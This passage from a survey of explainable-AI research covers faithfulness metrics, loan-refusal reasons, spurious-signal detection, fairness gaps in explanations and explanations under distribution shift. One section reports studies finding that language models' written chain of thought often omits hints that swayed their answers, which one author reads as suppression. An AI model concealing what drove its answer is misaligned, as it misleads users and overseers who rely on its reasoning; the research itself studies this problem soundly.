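| A | 1 and 2 | **0** | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 6 = 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **20 − 7 = 13** | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 20 − 6 = 14 | **20 − 1 = 19** |

A different explanation scores best on each metric, so any two of the metrics rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders. For instance, A scores better than B on Infidelity but worse on Sufficiency. Better replacement functions would not remove this disagreement, because it does not come from errors in the scores.

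Shanklin and colleagues break a metric into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response to each, and how to combine the results. In symbols,

$$\text{Faith}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\bigl[\ell(\omega)\bigr],$$

where $\nu$ picks the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ assesses each one and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments.

| Metric | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
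|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Copies with random changes | The score changes by the amount that the explanation predicts | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Copies with random sets of features replaced | Larger drops go with larger total importance | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | One copy without the marked features | The score falls | None needed |
| Sufficiency | One copy with only the marked features | The score stays high | None needed |

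ROAR does not fit this description, because it changes the model as well as the input. For the metrics that do fit, Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement is about what an explanation means. Marking two words could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Requiring the explanation to be faithful doesn't settle which meaning is intended, so whoever chooses the metric has to justify the choice by how the explanation will be used.

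The choice of replacement function, which determines what fills the removed part of an input, can be treated as part of an explanation's claim or as a source of measurement error. Suppose a test covers part of an image with a black square. Researchers who accept any response of the model as evidence can interpret the score as the effect of adding the black square. Those who want realistic inputs treat the square as a source of error.

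### Reasons for refusing a loan

American law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant its principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing these reasons. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Baseline Shapley to divide the difference in the log odds of default among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

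The first choice is the reference profile. Shanklin and colleagues favour one close to the approval threshold, because the notice should tell applicants where they fell short. The bank's researchers allow this, but their illustration sets each entry separately to a favourable value, at the 75th percentile. The resulting profile may not match any real applicant, and the calculation then mixes its entries with the refused applicant's.

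The second choice is how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log odds, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries independently add 2.5.

| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall in log odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
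| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A notice that listed two reasons would name missed payments and recent inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would help the applicant more. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not always work. If the model added the 4 points whenever *either* factor was bad, and both were, changing just one would not remove the points, so both factors would get a score of zero. The same happens with salary and taxable income in a model that can use either. The law does not prescribe a method for choosing the reasons, so a lender could defend either ranking, and the applicant's notice would depend on which one it chose.

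## Whether explanations reveal that a model relies on a biased signal

Before a bank tells applicants why its model refused them, it should check that the model relies on legitimate signals. High accuracy doesn't show that it does. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contain the same spurious signals as the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well. Developers therefore look for such signals in explanations. For example, LIME showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. But Ribeiro and colleagues knew to look for snow because they had picked the training photographs to teach the classifier that association, whereas an engineer who receives a finished model from someone else usually doesn't know which signal to look for.

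### Planted tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would help such an engineer. They trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted a spurious signal in the training images of one class, either a hospital's text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In one version of the hand data, only the pre-puberty X-rays had tags.

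To confirm that a network $f$ had learned the signal, they took images without it that the network had put in other classes, added the signal, and counted how many moved to the linked class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with the signal}) = j \,\bigm|\, f(x) \neq j\bigr).$$

Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85, and normal if its score is below 0.1 for every signal and class. They then compare heat maps with three measures based on structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

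- **Known signal.** The spurious model's map for an image with the signal, compared with an ideal map that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern.** The spurious model's map for an image without the signal, compared with a normal model's map for the same image. A high value is bad, because nothing in the map would alert the engineer.
- **False alarm.** The normal model's map for an image with the signal, compared with the spurious model's map. A high value is bad. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal one.

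The table shows the results for hand X-rays.

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known signal | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
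| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, with similar results for stripes, but they also highlighted the tag when the model did not rely on it. For the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). Across all tasks and methods, the spurious model's match was never more than 0.21 higher than the normal model's. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

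Some of these false alarms may reflect a real but small effect of the tag. A low spurious score means the tag rarely moves an image to the linked class, but the tag could still change the output a little, and gradients measure small changes. The tag's sharp edges may also attract high scores in any network. Guided backpropagation had the best score for known signals, but its maps hardly differed between spurious and normal models, so it may have marked the tag mainly because the tag stands out.

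The methods did much worse with blur. Even a perfect heat map could only mark the background, so the engineer could not tell from it whether the network used the scenery or its blurriness. The exact figures are uncertain because an appendix table gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

### When nobody suspects the signal

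Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that heat maps of ordinary images do not expose an unknown signal. The values alone are ambiguous, because a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 is weak on the paper's scale, so the maps of spurious and normal models did differ. But an engineer with only one model has no normal model to compare it with. Even with a normal model, the difference would be hard to interpret, because two normal models trained with different random seeds may also produce different maps.

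Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, responded that this kind of evaluation has serious weaknesses and that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals. They called for new techniques that use the information in the explanations. This leaves open whether a person looking at the maps would notice such signals.

An explanation can miss a biased signal when the signal's absence affects the prediction. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers added a patch to training images of sheep, and the model then often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause on a misclassified photograph because the patch was not there to highlight. The researchers found the cause by tracing the prediction back to the training images.

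Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other types of explanation. One, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as X-rays with tags. A linear classifier learns to separate the network's internal values for these images from its values for other images, which gives a direction for the concept. TCAV then checks whether moving the internal values in that direction raises the class score. It detected tags and stripes when the researchers tested for them, and raised fewer false alarms than heat maps, but it was less reliable at detecting blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results for spurious and normal models did not differ significantly.

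The other type, influence functions, estimates which training images most affect the model's error on a test image. For a tagged test image, a spurious model had more tagged images among the most influential training images. An engineer would still have to choose a tagged test image and notice what those training images had in common.

To study how people interpret these explanations, the researchers showed a dog-breed classifier to 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They warned one group about possible spurious signals. Participants rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

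| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV tended to reject the spurious model. SmoothGrad's heat maps helped somewhat, lowering the spurious model's rating from 4 to 3 without lowering the normal model's. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and someone who is hesitant may still install the model.

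In their ICLR paper, Adebayo and colleagues recommend explanations mainly for confirming a suspicion that a model relies on a visible signal. But someone with a specific suspicion can often test it more directly with the spurious score than with a heat map, by adding the signal to images and counting how many predictions change. Explanations would be most valuable for identifying signals that no one yet suspects, but the study found them weakest at this.

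Comparing many explanations may help more than inspecting them one at a time. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* describes SpRAy, a 2019 method that clusters the heat maps of many images to find the strategies a model uses. The cluster containing the tagged images could then stand out even if nobody had thought of tags. Signals that people cannot see are harder to find. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports earlier work by the same group on classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The group compared heat maps for the disease with heat maps for sex and race, and found that the classifiers used signs of sex and race even where people could not see them. That comparison also started from a suspicion that sex and race might matter.

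A developer can also make a biased model appear unbiased in explanations from methods that rely on unrealistic inputs, according to research reviewed in *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022).

### Worse explanations for some groups

Dai and colleagues mainly asked whether explanations are worse for some groups of people than for others. In their example, a diagnostic model relies on the hospital's name. The explanations for men show this, so doctors learn to distrust the model's predictions for men. The explanations for women wrongly highlight fever and heart rate, so doctors trust the model when it diagnoses women.

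In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured differences in fidelity between groups for methods that, like LIME, imitate a model with a simpler one. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the two models make the same prediction. The table shows how many percentage points LIME's fidelity for the worst-off group fell below its average.

| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
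|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The gaps in fidelity between groups were larger for neural networks, probably because a linear explanation fits them less well. The group with the least faithful explanations was not always the smallest. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, but only because its scores always add up to the prediction. This guarantees perfect fidelity for every group, even if the scores credit the wrong features. SHAP did have gaps when Balagopalan and colleagues limited its explanations to a few features, as people often do to keep them readable.

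Fidelity gaps can hide a model's bias or create the appearance of one. Let $B$ be the original model's decision and $E$ the simple model's, each 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, with bars for averages within groups 1 and 0. Then

$$(\bar E_1 - \bar E_0) - (\bar B_1 - \bar B_0) = (\bar E_1 - \bar B_1) - (\bar E_0 - \bar B_0).$$

The left side is the error in the apparent difference between the groups, and the right side is the difference in the simple model's average error. Suppose a bank's model approves 70% of men and 50% of women, while the simple model approves 60% and 55%. The simple model's errors are −10 points for men and +5 for women, so the explanation shows a difference of 5 points when the real difference is 20.

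Balagopalan and colleagues reduced LIME's fidelity gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets by giving extra weight to the points that a first version of the explanation got wrong. They also simulated an admissions officer who uses explained predictions to select law students. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences between the officer's accuracy for men and for women. They took the simulation's assumptions about human decisions from a study of a different task, so the result only illustrates a possible harm.

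Dai and colleagues covered more aspects of quality, including how stable an explanation is under small changes to the input and how many features it highlights. They tested 162 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method and measure, and found a statistically significant difference between groups in 30 of them (18.5%). Chance alone would produce about eight at their 5% threshold. The rate was 33.3% for integrated gradients, 29.6% for SHAP and 11.1% for LIME. Each test compared averages from five random splits of the same data. The splits share most of their rows, so the results may be less certain than they look.

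A newer study, *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), found differences much more often. It tested six attribution methods on five language models, including BERT and GPT-2, mostly on pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". Of 5,040 runs, 72.4% showed a significant difference between male and female sentences, and in 54.8% the difference was also at least 0.2 standard deviations. Training BERT and GPT-2 from scratch on balanced pairs did not remove the differences, so Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods contribute to them.

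The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The task in the balanced data was to identify gender, so the two groups were also the two classes, and missingness bias can make their scores differ. Suppose a model gives the correct gender a probability of 0.95, but answers "male" with a probability of 0.80 when the gendered word is missing. An explanation that marks the right word then gets a Comprehensiveness of $0.95 - 0.20 = 0.75$ for "she" and $0.95 - 0.80 = 0.15$ for "he". The explanations are equally good, and the difference comes from the test and the model. Dhaini and colleagues observed that the direction of the differences in faithfulness often depended more on the model than on the explanation method. However, missingness bias cannot directly account for the differences they found in how sensitive explanations were to small changes in the input, since measuring this sensitivity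 doesn't involve removing words.

Gaps in the training data may also cause the quality of explanations to differ between groups. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated training data that lacked part of one feature's range for the disadvantaged group. The smaller the remaining range, the more the quality of LIME's explanations differed between groups. Leaving out a relevant variable had a similar effect, as did making features relate to the outcome differently in each group. All these effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models. A better explanation method may therefore not be enough to remove these differences. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) add in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that even equal attributions would not ensure that every group can understand and act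 on them.

### Explanations that language models write

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Such text could name a signal like "the background is blurred", which a heat map cannot do. But a model can leave out the factor that decided its answer.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether a model's written reasoning omits a bias that influenced its answer. They biased the prompts, for instance by putting the correct answer to every worked example in the same position or by suggesting an answer. The models' answers shifted toward the biased answer, but their written reasoning did not mention the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic adapted the test for models trained to reason at length.

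1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that mentioned it, so greater length does not indicate that the reasoning discloses the hint. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

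Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and training method than on size. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%), followed by hints in which the user suggested an answer (53.9%).

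These percentages also depend on who or what judges the reasoning. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 influenced answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints from the user, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The higher rates in 2026 are therefore not clear evidence of progress since 2025.

A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. Final answers are usually shorter and leave out a lot, so brevity could also explain the difference. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

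The test covers a narrow range of behaviour. A model doesn't need to reason in writing to copy a suggested answer, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that most tests plant one known cue and look for one known effect. It describes how Arcuschin and colleagues instead planted no cue and looked for contradictions, such as a model answering "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" In its own experiments, *Would this change your answer?* varies ordinary prompts to see what changes the answer, and it also found reasoning that left out important parts of a decision.

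Written explanations can also differ between groups. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) found significant differences on all eight of its measures when only the demographic details in a prompt changed. The largest were in vocabulary and in how cautiously the model expressed itself. If the study measured the size of each difference regardless of direction, as its figures suggest, random variation between two texts would also count as a difference. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) separates the causes more carefully. Language models made mistakes about certain feature values regardless of the person's group, but those values were more common in some groups, so the explanations for those groups were less faithful. The tone of an explanation and the features it mentioned depended mainly on whether the prompt disclosed the protected characteristic and which group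 it named.

Omissions in written reasoning have a different cause from errors in feature attributions. An attribution comes from a separate procedure, which can mislead by giving the model unfamiliar inputs. Written reasoning is part of the model's own output and can leave out the deciding factor even when every prompt is ordinary text. Neither a better replacement function nor Counterfactual Training would fix these omissions.

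An attribution method might even detect an influence that the written reasoning omits. The hint test detects the hint's influence by comparing answers with and without it, and a method that removed each sentence of the prompt in turn would make the same comparison without anyone having to know which sentence was the hint. Removing sentences would not reveal a bias in the position of the correct answers, because that bias, like a blurred background, is not located in any one part of the input. Adebayo and colleagues found the opposite error, heat maps that marked tags the model did not rely on. The hint test counts only omissions, so it cannot show how often written reasoning cites a factor that made no difference.

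## Explanations of inputs unlike the training data

An input can be unlike the training data even before an explanation method removes anything from it, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or a classifier for film reviews starts to receive restaurant reviews. The model still returns an answer. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits, then gave it pictures of clothes. The network often gave a probability of about 99% that a shirt was an eight.

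### Why an attribution gives no warning

An attribution divides up whatever score the model produced. Integrated gradients attributions add up to the difference between that score and the score for the baseline. If a model gives a picture of a shirt a score of 0.99 for "eight" and a blank baseline picture 0.10, the attributions for the shirt's pixels add up to 0.89, the same total as for a real eight with the same score. Shapley values work the same way, and neither formula has a term for how much training data lies near the input. Conditional Shapley values don't solve the problem, because they also have to add up to the model's output for the complete input, however strange it is.

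A heat map may look the same for an input unlike the training data, even when the model's prediction changes. Suppose a model calculates the log odds of a tumour as a weighted sum of pixel values, with no constant, and gives a scan a probability of 0.90. If a new scanner doubles every pixel value, each pixel's contribution doubles, the log odds rise from 2.2 to 4.4, and the probability becomes 0.99. If the software scales each heat map to its own largest value, the two maps look identical.

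For some networks the link between map and score is exact. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, consider networks that average their last layer of features over the image and then apply a linear layer. Let $M_c(u,v)$ be the evidence for class $c$ at position $(u,v)$, on a grid of $H$ by $W$ positions. Then

$$\sum_{u,v} M_c(u,v) = HW\,(z_c - b_c),$$

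where $z_c$ is the logit and $b_c$ a constant. Grad-CAM displays the positive part of $M_c$, so its map rearranges evidence that the score already sums up. The location of the evidence could still reveal an error, if unreliable predictions tended to come from odd parts of the picture.

### The 2020 debugging tests

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) checked whether heat maps look different when a model receives unfamiliar input. They made maps for pictures of clothes using a network trained on such pictures, and for the same pictures using networks trained on digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The table compares the maps from the clothes network with those from two of the other networks. Visual similarity is 1 for identical maps, and rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance.

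| Method | Similarity, digits network | Rank correlation, digits network | Similarity, ImageNet network | Rank correlation, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.46 | −0.01 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| VarGrad | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Many of the maps looked alike even though their rankings of the pixels were mostly unrelated. A person who sees the outline of a shirt in the digits network's map could easily conclude that the network had recognized the shirt. An analyst could only discover that the rankings differ by training a second network on clothes, and would then have no reason to use the first. A different random seed might also change the rankings.

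Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. In one condition, the dogs belonged to breeds that the model had not been trained on. Participants did not recommend that model, but this was because of the wrong labels, not the heat maps.

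Participants also relied on the predictions when the model had either of two other faults. When it had learned from mislabelled pictures, their median ratings were 1 or 2. The maps would have been little help, because a training picture's map looked much the same whether its label had been right or wrong (similarities from 0.73 to 0.99). Participants also rejected a model whose top layer had random weights, mainly because of its labels. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, gave nearly the same maps after the researchers randomised the upper layers of a network.

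Adebayo and colleagues caution that this reliance on labels may be due to the task. Many people can tell a poodle from a beagle, but someone who cannot judge the label, such as a patient looking at an X-ray, has only the map and the model's confidence to go by.

### X-rays from a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues (2026) tested heat maps in that harder setting. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then applied them to X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs. Depending on the network and the site, 47% to 66% of the positive decisions were wrong.

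They summarised each map by its enrichment, the share of the attribution that falls on the chest divided by the share of the picture that the chest occupies. If sensible-looking maps indicated correct decisions, correct flags would have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct flag from the convolutional network scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The margin is the distance between the network's output and its decision threshold.

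| Score | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of the Grad-CAM map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Margin | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The maps carried some information in Hanoi, but a detector built beforehand could not use it. At the training hospital, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, after accounting for confidence. The detector therefore learned to treat concentrated maps as a sign of error, but in Hanoi the relation was reversed. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector changed its score by +0.002 at the training hospital, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. For both networks and all sites, the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011.

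Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of the reversal to the mix of findings at each hospital, because enrichment was close to chance within a single finding. Enrichment is also a crude summary of a map, since even a false alarm about fluid around the lungs will normally be based on something in the chest. Other properties of a map might work better. They also did not test how radiologists use the maps. Still, the result supports the 2020 warning with real changes of hospital instead of clothes and digits, and LIME and SHAP gave similar results to Grad-CAM.

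The most serious failure at Stanford was missed edema (fluid in the lungs). The convolutional network detected 42.4% of cases at the training hospital but only 0.8% at Stanford. A heat map beside each flagged X-ray could not reveal this failure, because missed cases are not flagged. The network still ranked the Stanford patients fairly well, so the fault lay in a threshold that no longer suited the scores. The hospital could reset the threshold using a sample of labelled local X-rays.

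People are also poor at guessing which inputs differ from a model's training data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) took classifiers trained on one of two American collections of chest X-rays and tested them on the other. In most settings, the classifiers' confidence was less reliable on X-rays with no other diseases than on those with several. The simple cases were less like the training data, in which patients usually had more than one disease.

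### Text classifiers in a new domain

One might expect explanations to become less faithful when a text classifier moves to a new kind of text. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on each of six collections of reviews and tested each model on its own collection and two others. They rescaled Sufficiency and Comprehensiveness so that higher is better for both. Leaving aside negative drops, which count as zero, their Comprehensiveness is

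$$\frac{f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \text{ with } E \text{ removed})_{\hat y}}{f(x)_{\hat y} - f(\text{blank text})_{\hat y}}.$$

The table shows results for the model trained on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Scaled attention multiplies the model's attention weights by their gradients.

| Test data | Sufficiency: random | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention | Comprehensiveness: random | Integrated gradients | Scaled attention |
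|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

On film-review sentences, integrated gradients and a random choice of words both score 0.41 for Sufficiency. Integrated gradients scores only 0.25 on Yelp, so without the comparison to random words it would seem far more faithful on the film-review sentences. Its Comprehensiveness rises by half from Yelp to whole film reviews, from 0.16 to 0.24, but its lead over random words rises only from 0.04 to 0.05.

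The pattern holds in most of the 12 moves to a new domain. Comprehensiveness rose in 8 for integrated gradients and in 10 for random words, and Sufficiency fell in 8 for both. The scores evidently follow the model's general sensitivity to missing words, which changes with the domain. The formula can add to the effect. If removing the marked words lowers confidence by 0.10 and blanking the whole text lowers it by 0.50, the score is 0.20. If the model is less confident in the new domain and blanking the text lowers confidence by only 0.40, the same drop of 0.10 scores 0.25.

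Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting a method in a new domain only if it beats random scores, and trusting it more when it beats them by a wider margin. Only scaled attention always beat them. Comparing a method with random scores corrects for the general sensitivity but not for every effect of unfamiliar input, since the method could still be good at finding the words that cause an erratic response.

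They also tested select-predict models, which classify a text from a highlight alone. In 9 of the 12 moves to new data, the version that trains the selector and classifier together did not perform significantly differently from a model that read the full text. With only five runs per model, this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. Some select-predict results were clearly worse. FRESH, another such model, was trained on Yelp with highlights from scaled attention and had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 59.3 on film-review sentences, compared with 86.8 for the full-text model.

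*Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that methods which explain an image by searching for a small set of important regions perform poorly under distribution shift. Its own method reduces this problem by taking the model's uncertainty into account. The 2022 study often found apparent gains on text, but these don't contradict the newer finding, because randomly chosen words showed gains too.

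### People deciding with a model's help

People might notice that an input is unlike a model's training data even if the explanations give no warning. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with 1,296 online participants for each of three tasks. The tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and to identify a person's profession from a short biography. The models for the first two tasks were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and the third only on biographies of at least 281 characters, so younger defendants and shorter biographies were unlike the training data.

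Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table shows the percent accuracy of participants without help and of the model on the same cases.

| Task | People, familiar | Model, familiar | People, unfamiliar | Model, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| Reoffending | 60.0 | 65.5 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Profession | 63.5 | 84.1 | 68.4 | 76.6 |

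People helped by the model did worse than the model alone on familiar cases. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, but they never beat the model by a statistically significant amount. In the crime tasks, participants agreed with the model's wrong predictions less often when cases were unfamiliar, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that people can recognise such mistakes. However, in the pretrial task, the answers of participants who never saw a prediction also matched the model's wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases, so at least part of the difference must come from people and the model making different errors on these cases. In the profession task, agreement with wrong predictions was mostly no lower for unfamiliar cases.

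Some participants had interactive explanations, which let them change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed. These did not improve accuracy or reduce agreement with wrong predictions compared with fixed highlights. Participants in the crime tasks still found them more useful, and those who had used them were more likely to name age or race among the features that had influenced them most. Users can also create inputs unlike the training data, such as by lowering a defendant's age from 30 to 20 when the training data has no one in the younger age group. They then see a prediction with no warning that it is less reliable.

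The participants were crowdworkers and the models were simple linear ones, so judges with better models might behave differently. However, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) also found variation between tasks. It tested combinations of human and AI judgments on new topics and found that the relationship between the two can vary in ways that are hard to anticipate.

### Attaching uncertainty to an explanation

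A separate measure of unfamiliarity can supply the warning that an attribution lacks. Delaney and colleagues recommend two for counterfactual explanations, which show an altered input that would have received a different prediction. The first, the trust score, uses only distances to the training data:

$$T(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest class other than the predicted one}}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the predicted class}}.$$

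The second, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network many times with random units switched off and records the average and spread of its outputs.

The pictures of clothes had significantly lower trust scores than the digits, even where the network's confidence was high. The scores also revealed poor explanations. One popular method that uses an autoencoder to produce plausible counterfactuals often generated blurry digits with an average trust score of 0.977, meaning they were about as close to another class as to their own. Retrieving the nearest real digit from another class gave explanations that the network classified more consistently. Delaney and colleagues note that no one had yet tested which inputs users would regard as out-of-distribution.

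Because the trust score is a ratio of distances, it can be low either because an input is ambiguous or because it is unfamiliar. A smudged digit halfway between a three and a five might be at distance 2 from both classes, giving a score of 1. An image of a shirt, at distances of 52 and 50, gets a similar score of 1.04 even though it is far from both classes. More training data would help mainly with unfamiliar inputs like the shirt.

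Statisticians separate the two by asking what happens when the model's parameters $\Theta$ vary, as they do between networks trained with different seeds:

$$\text{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\text{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \Theta]\bigr)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Var}(y \mid x, \Theta)\bigr]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If ten networks all give a tumour a probability of 0.5, the epistemic part of the variance is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If five of them output 0 and five output 1, the average is still 0.5, but the epistemic part is 0.25 and the aleatoric part is 0.

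### Withholding the explanation

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, use this distinction to decide what to show.

1. If epistemic uncertainty is high, withhold the explanation and tell the user that the model lacks data for such cases.
2. If only aleatoric uncertainty is high, show a similar training example from another class. The classes overlap here, so one should be close by.
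3. If both are low, show a feature attribution, which should be stable.

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found support for the first step on four tabular datasets with five types of model. Attributions changed more under noise, missing values and shuffled features when epistemic uncertainty was higher. Uncertainty also separated faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and the results also held for photographs of tomato leaves. The check takes little compute, since Monte Carlo dropout needs tens of model runs while LIME needs thousands.

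Low uncertainty does not prove that an input resembles the training data. For some models, Mikriukov and colleagues estimated uncertainty by training a random forest alongside the model and measuring how much the forest's trees disagreed. Far outside the training data, each tree returns the prediction for its outermost region, so the trees can agree on an input unlike any they were trained on. Deciding which inputs are realistic is also the weak point of the context indicators in the complexity theorems.

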